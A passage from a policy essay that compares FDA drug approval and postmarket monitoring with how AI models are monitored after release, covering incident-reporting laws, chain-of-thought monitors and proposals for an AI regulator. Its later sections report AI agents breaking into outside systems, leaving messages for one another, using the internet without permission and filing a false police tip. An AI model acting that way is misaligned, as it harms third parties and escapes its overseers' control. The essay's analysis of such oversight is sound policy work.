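- Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of every year.
- FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval.

In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA proposed to consider a confirmatory trial "underway" only if enrolment has started, the company has made progress, and the planned completion date is realistic for a diligent company. These conditions address the recruitment problem that also delays required safety studies.

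The early signs are good. Of 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but a vaccine for a tropical disease had a confirmatory study under way or completed (Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect*). In March 2024, FDA rejected two applications from Regeneron for a blood cancer drug because the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough (Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*). FDA's cancer data suggest that requiring trials to start before approval can save time. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that conversion to full approval took an average of three years if the trial was already running at approval and 4.9 years if it started later. Companies with promising drugs may start their trials earlier anyway, so the requirement may not save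 two years for every drug.

However, much of the change began before the law. The share of cancer approvals with a trial already under way rose from 63% between 1992 and 2013 to 85% between 2014 and 2024, and most of the second period was before the law.

The evidence on faster withdrawal consists largely of one case. In the confirmatory trial of melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto), a drug for multiple myeloma, more patients died on the drug than on the comparison drug. The company contested the withdrawal, and FDA completed it seven months after proposing it. Makena's withdrawal took 30 months, but bevacizumab's took only 11, under the old rules. A trial that shows extra deaths is also harder to dispute than one that shows no benefit.

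FDA does not have to use its new powers, and does not always do so. In September 2025, it gave accelerated approval to elamipretide (Forzinity) for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company did not have to start enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial until early 2026. It had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher, which it would receive on approval, for faster FDA review of a drug. A rule requiring enrollment to start before approval could have kept the drug from these patients indefinitely.

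Eteplirsen is harder to justify. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, still sells it without confirmatory data ten years after its approval. In November 2025, Sarepta reported that two similar drugs had not significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks, and said it would seek full approval for them anyway.

### What patients gained from earlier access

The case for accelerated approval is that waiting for proof also causes deaths. HIV drugs and imatinib (Gleevec), which transformed treatment of a form of leukaemia, reached patients early through this route. Merck estimates that patients received its cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) about three years sooner than they otherwise would have. One study cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues credits early access to cancer drugs with 263,000 extra years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half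 months each.

Naci and colleagues made a more detailed estimate for Medicare patients. They used insurance claims to work out how many people had received a drug for each of the 90 cancer uses during that use's provisional period, then applied the survival results from the trials. They estimated that about 179,000 people gained a total of 76,000 years of life between 2012 and 2022, an average of about five months each.

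Three of the 90 uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the years of life gained. Forty-one uses produced no gain, and four shortened life. About 45% of the patients received a drug for a use that trials eventually linked to longer survival, and 17% received one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion on these drugs, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

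When the claims did not show which of several similar uses a patient had received nivolumab for, the researchers chose the one with the largest benefit, which could make the estimate too high. They also assumed no gain where survival data were missing, which could make it too low. Neither figure includes improvements in quality of life.

Defenders can reasonably reply that nobody knew in advance which three uses would matter most, so a stricter system might have delayed them along with the failures. But regulators have some clues. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed people from drug companies, insurers and patient groups, who considered a small effect on the surrogate a warning sign. The median response rate had been only 24% among 23 cancer uses that FDA approved on trials without a comparison group and later withdrew.

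Faster confirmatory trials would also improve the tradeoff. Naci and colleagues estimated that if the provisional period had been capped at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained would have fallen to about $179,000. Patients would still have had early access to the best drugs, and fewer would have taken drugs that did not help them.

Stricter rules for accelerated approval will not cover every drug with uncertain benefits, because FDA also grants regular approvals based on surrogates, without the same duty to confirm the benefit. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports that most of FDA's approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were surrogate-based regular approvals for new uses of existing drugs.

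### Why removal is harder than refusal

Manufacturers do not contest most withdrawals. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*, a review of approvals from 1992 to 2025, found that manufacturers requested 92% of withdrawals. They have appealed against FDA's proposals to withdraw approval only three times. Doctors may stop using a drug before the regulator acts. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research in which the use of cancer drugs fell after a negative confirmatory trial.

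When a company does resist withdrawal, it can usually keep selling the drug until its dispute with FDA is over, whereas patients cannot buy a new drug that FDA has refused while the company disputes the decision. A company that expects to lose a withdrawal dispute can therefore still earn money by prolonging it. Makena remained on sale for 30 months during its dispute, and the General Court's order restored Ocaliva's authorisation for almost three months.

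Evidence can also become harder to obtain once a drug is on sale. Volunteers are scarcer, especially for a rare disease, and those in the comparison group may leave the trial to take the drug. The result is then more likely to be late or ambiguous, and regulators may keep the drug on sale based on an ambiguous result that would not have justified approving it.

Approval also creates a group of patients who may believe the drug is helping them. In 2023, FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. FDA still granted full approval for patients who could walk, citing gains on secondary measures that parents considered meaningful. It also extended provisional approval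 to patients who could not walk.

After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments. Parents campaigned to restore access, and the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. In January 2026, it formally removed its approval for patients who could not walk.

RotaShield, by contrast, was off the market three months after CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination, and no child depended on continuing to receive it. Accelerated approval is for patients with serious illnesses and few alternatives, who are the least willing to give up a drug when a trial fails to show that it works.

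FDA has the most influence over a company just before approval, when the company still needs its consent to sell the drug. If FDA requires a well-designed trial to be enrolling patients by then, it is less likely to face years of dispute over a drug already in use. Faster withdrawal helps only after a trial has produced a result that FDA can act on.

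## How AI models are monitored after release today

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Regulators therefore can't make approval conditional on studies or restrictions. Monitoring depends on disclosure and reporting laws, most of which took effect in 2025 or later, and on what developers choose to do. AI in medical devices is an exception, because FDA reviews many of these products before they go on sale.

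### AI in medical devices

FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. A drug stays the same after approval, but a company can retrain a device's software on new data, and a significant change normally needs a new application. FDORA, the 2022 law that also reformed accelerated approval, lets FDA authorise such changes in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

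Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, and hospitals are about to buy a new type of scanner. The plan could let the company retrain the software on images from the new scanner if the new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a test set and does no worse on older scanners. If the company also wanted the software to look for tumours, it would need a new application.

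Software can also become less accurate when nobody changes it, because a hospital buys different equipment or treats different patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA encouraged companies to plan for monitoring performance in use, and that September it asked for public comment on how to measure that performance. FDA can order surveillance of some higher-risk devices, but it has no general rule that companies must keep checking their AI's accuracy after sale. Manufacturers must, however, report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, usually within 30 days. This is passive surveillance and has its usual weakness, since a missed stroke leads to a report only if somebody realises that the software missed it.

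### Lists of risks

For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent to a risk management plan comes from the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has placed extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

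The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks for every such model: help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and humans losing control of the model. They must also look for other risks. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The AI Office can question the report, but the developer does not need its approval to release the model.

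California and New York have similar laws for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. In New York, these developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce serious risks, and review it at least once a year. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

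Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish a transparency report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that this duty also applies to smaller developers of such models. Large developers already published system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards.

A developer's account of its own safeguards can be wrong. Anthropic, which makes Claude, corrected an earlier safety report after finding that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Illinois will require independent audits of whether companies comply with its law, which could catch some such errors.

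### Watching how people use a model

OpenAI and Anthropic run most of their models as online services, so they can examine what users ask and how the model responds. Drug regulators cannot see how patients use a medicine in comparable detail. The AI companies' automatic filters, called classifiers, check for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and can block it.

Companies have added further checks for agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and an automatic review of agents' actions. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during a cybersecurity test. The company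 had not applied this safeguard to its internal tests.

Monitoring by the developer also fails when people use a route the developer isn't watching. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

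Developers have even less information about open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these models urgently need an incident reporting system that does not depend on developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

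Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to active surveillance. It will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

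Outside researchers depend heavily on what companies let them see. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs that OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

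Some researchers monitor AI models without the companies' cooperation. Transluce, a research lab, used data from the open web to find that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found activity on other government sites that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

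There is no public count of how often agents exceed their instructions. In August 2026, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside the computer environments it had confined them to. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not answered this question or released the logs he wanted. Without that count and the number of tasks the agents performed, outsiders cannot calculate a rate or tell whether it is rising.

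### What companies must report

The table lists the main reporting laws. The EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice, because the Act requires reports only "without undue delay". The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the three state laws.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | What else it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Risk assessment, information and access for the Commission, restriction or recall of a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
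| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Registration, published safety frameworks, quarterly risk summaries; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Independent audits of compliance |

In New York, a company must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that give it good reason to believe one has. The 72-hour deadline therefore doesn't limit how long a company can take to notice an incident.

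The definitions also leave out many failures. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI incidents, describes the state's thresholds. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the files that contain what it has learned), counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face breach, so the clause on loss of control would not have covered it. The post adds that the reports will be exempt from the state's public records law.

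The EU law does seem to have covered that breach. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

The US federal government relies mainly on demands and voluntary guidance. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

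*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. This definition is much broader than New York's clause on loss of control. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. Hoefer points out that companies may hesitate to write candid reports because a prosecutor or plaintiff could use them as evidence of what the company knew.

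Companies also publish incidents voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its policy for disclosing cases of unintended model behavior, and the total later reached nine. According to Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*, the company does not claim that the list is complete and chooses which cases to publish by their severity.

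Governments are considering stronger rules. In November, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach of its Medicare portal, and its prime minister announced a new AI safety regulator that will be able to impose large penalties. The government has agreed only to "consider" mandatory incident reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), and it does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report and that disclosure is currently at their discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. California also published recommendations for further AI safety legislation in November.

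### Restricting access and stopping a model

Developers limit who can use some of their strongest features, much as a REMS can limit a drug to certified prescribers, but the company usually sets the conditions itself. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave selected cybersecurity companies access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix security flaws. In newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also restricts a wide range of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. Its earlier safeguards mainly aimed to stop novices from recreating known bioweapons. According to a report quoted by WDBO, this is no longer clearly enough, because current models can assist with complex research.

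The US government stopped a released model in June 2026, although it had no AI safety law for the purpose. On 12 June, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department placed both under export controls. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (found a way around its safeguards). The administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

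The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, which it did that evening. The company objected that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. LBC notes that two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The company said this order did not follow principles of fair, fact-based regulation.

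Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes the research firm Gartner as calling this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. But in 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority had already led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month. Both cases involved online services, which a company can switch off within hours, whereas nobody can recall an open model from the people who have already downloaded it.

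### How long it took to notice the incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic entered or misused other organisations' computer systems several times. The table shows when the developer recognised each incident and when it told those affected. In every case, the company was training or testing the model, even if customers could already use the same model elsewhere.

| Incident | Model and its status | When it happened | Developer recognised it | Those affected learned from the developer |
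|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, in testing | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 to 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | Internal OpenAI agent, in training or testing | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September |
| Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, in testing | From April | By 30 July | Two of the three by 30 July |
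| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, already released, in testing | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot | Internal OpenAI model, in training | 20 September | Within about 15 minutes | Not applicable |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company that day to ask whether it was affected, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own network. Willison says in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

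OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged related activity, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The people leading the response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance.

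The software that reads models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the software knowing how the incident unfolded.

An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI discovered the breach up to 54 days later, while reviewing billions of past training and testing runs, and took another 29 days to report it. That reporting delay was almost ten times New York's 72-hour reporting limit, though New York's law might not have covered the incident.

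OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. A reporting duty would be more useful if governments also named an office to receive the reports.

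Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises, and that the earliest incidents dated from April. It had run the exercises with Irregular, an outside testing company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). PBS reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. The breaches might have remained unknown if Anthropic had not reviewed its tests.

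The Philadelphia police hadn't noticed their incident either. Claude had submitted false information about an unsolved murder through a public website, but the site's filter marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic also found that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US government website between May and August, although it was supposed to use a practice form.

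Outsiders have also forced disclosure. A group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it.

Detection was much faster in September, after OpenAI had begun requiring that its most capable models' reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. On 20 September, the software flagged a model's attempt to reach an outside chatbot within about 15 minutes, and a researcher began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training run after about two and a half hours. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

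## Whether the drug record supports releasing AI models under mandated monitoring

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. In September, after extending its monitoring, it took about 15 minutes to notice a model's attempt to reach an outside chatbot. A government could require all developers to meet the September standard of monitoring and, in exchange, let them release models before tests have settled what those models can do.

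### The case for releasing first

People use a general-purpose model for far more purposes than its developer can test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, observe that testers tend to study dangers they have already imagined. Supervisors ran stress tests before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, but did not assume a large enough fall in house prices. This point supports the case for early release, though Carpenter and Ezell do not make that case themselves. Real users soon try things that no tester thought of. Similarly, mass vaccination revealed a risk of myocarditis that was missing from the EU's first risk management plan for Comirnaty.

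A company that runs its model as an online service can also monitor it more closely than any regulator can monitor a medicine. The developer can record every request and answer, whereas FDA has to infer an infection from a hospital's bill. The developer can also change the model for all users at once or switch it off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Seven hours later, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company had suspended both models. By contrast, the drug Makena stayed on sale for 30 months after FDA proposed to withdraw it.

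Testing before release also takes time. The analyst Alan Al-Qareh, quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, argues that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date after six months. If governments copied drug approval, users would get obsolete models, and only the largest companies could afford to comply. He would instead make developers buy insurance from independent firms that assess each model, and hold developers liable for the damage they cause. That would encourage caution about ordinary harms but do less to prevent a disaster too large for the developer or its insurer to pay for.

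The objection about delay applies to a ten-year timetable, but one prominent 2026 proposal allows up to 30 days. Waiting a month for a new model is also easier than waiting a month for the first treatment for a fatal disease, because people can keep using the previous model. The wait would do more harm if the new model brought a large medical advance. But the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that there is little clear evidence of the specific benefits of AI products, so nobody can yet weigh those benefits against a delay, as FDA tries to do with a drug.

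### The case for a gate before release

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators are potentially most powerful just before approval, because the company cannot sell the product until it complies. It says the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market.

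Required safety studies of approved drugs often fall behind schedule. In 2024, 40% of those that should have started were off schedule. Carpenter and Ezell cite an older count of 85 studies required for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another eight for review. An AI developer would have as little reason as a drug company to hurry a study that could reduce its sales.

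Requiring approval before release also affects how companies behave between approvals. Drug companies make more from their newest products than from their older ones, so they want the regulator to think well of them when they next apply. AI developers release models much more often than drug companies release drugs, which should strengthen this incentive. Fines are a weaker incentive because, according to the AI Now Institute, they are often a routine expense for large technology companies.

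Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for drug-style approval of AI models twice in autumn 2026. On an October podcast, he said that FDA approval takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI deserves at least as much scrutiny, according to Financial Express' *Same as pharma*. In a later interview, which Libnanews' *AI* dates to 3 November, he proposed that companies give an independent authority strong statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. He accused the industry of wanting to repeat the thalidomide mistake and said that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*).

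Thalidomide is a good example of the harm that requiring approval before sale can prevent, because FDA did not approve it until decades after it had caused limb defects in babies. But those defects are visible at birth, and researchers can count them. Hinton's proposal would need AI tests that measure benefit and harm about as well, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that such tests exist. Drug regulators know most of the ways a medicine can injure the liver and have long experience estimating how often this happens. For many dangers from AI, nobody can give a reliable probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell consider this uncertainty, together with the difficulty of enforcing strict tests, the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

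The AI Now Institute reaches a similar view for a different reason. It thinks requiring approval before release would work best for particular applications, such as software that selects job applicants, because a regulator can check whether the product does what its maker claims. It may be impossible to list in advance every harm that the general model underneath could cause.

But weak tests don't show that monitoring would work better. FDA's first powers applied only to drugs already on the market, which a 1906 law let the government inspect and remove. After several crises and improvements in testing methods, the government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could similarly learn from lighter rules, but that the most severe failures could leave a situation that is hard to escape.

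### Proposals for both

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring approval before release, with outside audits, as well as monitoring afterwards. Once a model was released, developers would have to report incidents and near misses, and restrict, suspend or retire the model if it proved harmful. The institute accepts that drug-style review may miss unexpected abilities and effects that spread across society, and says covering them may require more monitoring after release.

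Drug regulation is meant to use monitoring in addition to thorough trials, and it has worked better that way than when monitoring replaced them. An AI model released before adequate testing would be like a cancer drug sold on provisional evidence, which patients can take for years before anyone knows whether it prolongs their lives.

The idea of an FDA for AI predates ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" in 2016, and in a January 2022 poll, 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing, predicted it would lead to technological stagnation.

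The heads of the leading AI companies returned to the subject after the government shut down Fable 5. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposal that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI supported it within a day. The table compares the main suggestions.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Main requirement or power |
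|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | New licensing agency | A licence above a certain level of capability, set tests before release, and independent audits; the agency could take the licence away |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Well-funded regulator, supported by independent evaluators | Approval before release, incident reports afterwards, and a duty to withdraw harmful models |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Federal agency similar to the one for aviation | Legal power to block unsafe models |
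| Hassabis, July 2026 | Body funded by AI companies and backed by the US government | Review up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first and compulsory once the tests have proved themselves |
| Hinton, autumn 2026 | Independent authority | Statistical evidence that benefits outweigh harms |

Judging by the drug evidence, the most important difference between reviews is whether the reviewer can refuse approval. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering reviewing new AI models, but the review would not necessarily block a release. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not oversight. She also doubts that the government could find independent reviewers, since most of the people who can evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them.

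### What developers can observe

Monitoring has worked for medicines when analysts could count the people exposed, recognise the harm and compare its frequency with a background rate. Hosted AI models meet some of these conditions better than drugs do, and others much worse.

A developer can easily count exposure because it knows how many requests its model answered, but outsiders usually don't know, as Congressman Casar found when Anthropic left his questions unanswered. It is harder to say what people were exposed to. A drug's molecule is the same for every patient, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies can alter a model by training it further or connecting it to software that gives it new tools, and that findings about one version may not apply to another. Totals can also mislead, as they did with myocarditis after the mRNA vaccines. If a model misbehaves only when it controls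 a web browser, a count dominated by ordinary chats could hide the problem.

Recognising the harm is much harder. The FDA found ARIA insufficient for 58% of the safety concerns it considered, mostly because the records contained too little detail. A developer's logs have a similar gap, since they contain everything the model wrote but almost nothing about what happened next. If a model tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the log may end with the user thanking it and not show whether they were harmed. The victim may also be someone other than the user. An employer might use a model to reject job applicants who never learn that AI was involved, so they have no reason to complain. In medicine, doctors and insurers provide a further check by refusing to recommend or pay for products they distrust, but the AI Now Institute sees no mature equivalent for AI.

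Monitoring is better suited to catching unauthorised actions by agents than bad advice, because logs record the harmful actions themselves. When an agent breaks into a website, the log contains the commands it used, so a reviewer can find them without hearing from the victim. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way, though it had to search billions of training and testing runs.

Developers can also make fairer comparisons than FDA can with insurance claims. They can randomly assign users to the old or new version of a model, which removes the confounding that arises when doctors choose who gets a drug. If users of the new version report 20% more invented references, the new version is probably the cause. But the experiment only measures differences between the versions, so it can't detect harms that both cause equally, such as making users worse at writing or helping fraudsters.

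Monitoring reduces harm only if somebody acts on what it finds. In June 2026, a monitoring tool flagged activity related to the later attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff let the test continue. An outside authority would need its own experts to challenge such decisions. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI regulators to have funding comparable to that of Britain's aviation regulator, which has over 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million.

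The regulator would also need a standard of evidence for withdrawing a model. The FDA gave Makena's manufacturer a hearing and left the drug on sale in the meantime. The order against Fable 5 took effect the same evening, but Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. A law could let the regulator suspend a model immediately but require the regulator to justify the decision within days.

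### How much harm occurs before a model is withdrawn

A simple formula estimates the harm that monitoring permits:

harm before removal = harm rate × uses per day × days to detect, decide and withdraw

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model causes a serious harm once in every 10 million uses, and people use it a billion times a day. That is 100 harms a day. If the developer needs 30 days to detect the problem, decide what to do and withdraw the model, the total is

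1/10,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 × 30 = 3,000 harms

AI's clearest advantage over drugs is that a developer can switch a model off within hours, but this shortens only the last of these steps. Cutting withdrawal from a day to an hour would prevent fewer than 100 of the 3,000 harms. Delays in detection and decision matter far more. At the same rate, the 54 days that OpenAI may have needed to discover the Medicare breach would allow 5,400 harms before anyone decided how to respond. The almost four months between Israel's first warning about myocarditis and the change to the US label would allow about 12,000.

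A developer can also reduce the number of uses by releasing the model gradually, and the case for monitored release is probably strongest when they do. Gradual release helps because investigations do not become much faster when there are more victims. Suppose only 1% of users get the model at first, so that one harm occurs each day. If analysts recognise the problem after ten cases and need another 30 days to investigate and withdraw the model, there are 40 harms in total. With a full release, the ten cases would arrive in less than three hours, but the investigation and withdrawal would still take 30 days, and the total would be about 3,010.

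Whether 40 or 3,000 harms are acceptable depends on what the harms are and what users gain. Drug regulators regularly make such judgements. CDC continued to recommend mRNA vaccines to young men because it expected the vaccines to prevent far more hospital admissions than they would cause cases of myocarditis. The judgement was possible because each case affected one person, most patients recovered quickly, and officials could change their advice before many more people fell ill.

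The formula is not reassuring when a single event would be a catastrophe. Suppose that once in every 10 trillion uses, a model helps someone start an epidemic that kills millions. The expected number of such events in 30 days is 0.003, far below 3,000, but the chance of at least one is about 0.3% in those 30 days and 3.6% over a year. Faster detection does not reduce the chance of the first event, and even if the developer switched the model off a second later, the epidemic would already have begun.

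A good safety record would not settle the matter either. By the rule of three, a year without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about three a year at the same level of use. Even if the true rate were one a year, the first year would have a 37% chance of passing without a catastrophe. Monitoring works for ordinary harms because analysts learn from early cases and protect later users, but after a catastrophe there may be no later users to protect.

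Monitoring can still help if a disaster has warning signs, such as the fall in neutrophil count that doctors watch for in patients on clozapine. A developer might notice a user asking a series of questions about growing a dangerous virus and block the account before the user has made anything. Near-miss reports can also give warning. But somebody has to know which signs to look for and act on them in time, and doctors learned what to look for with clozapine from patients who had already fallen ill.

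### Released weights, misuse and internal use

The argument so far assumes a hosted model, ordinary users and harm that begins after release. Each assumption can fail.

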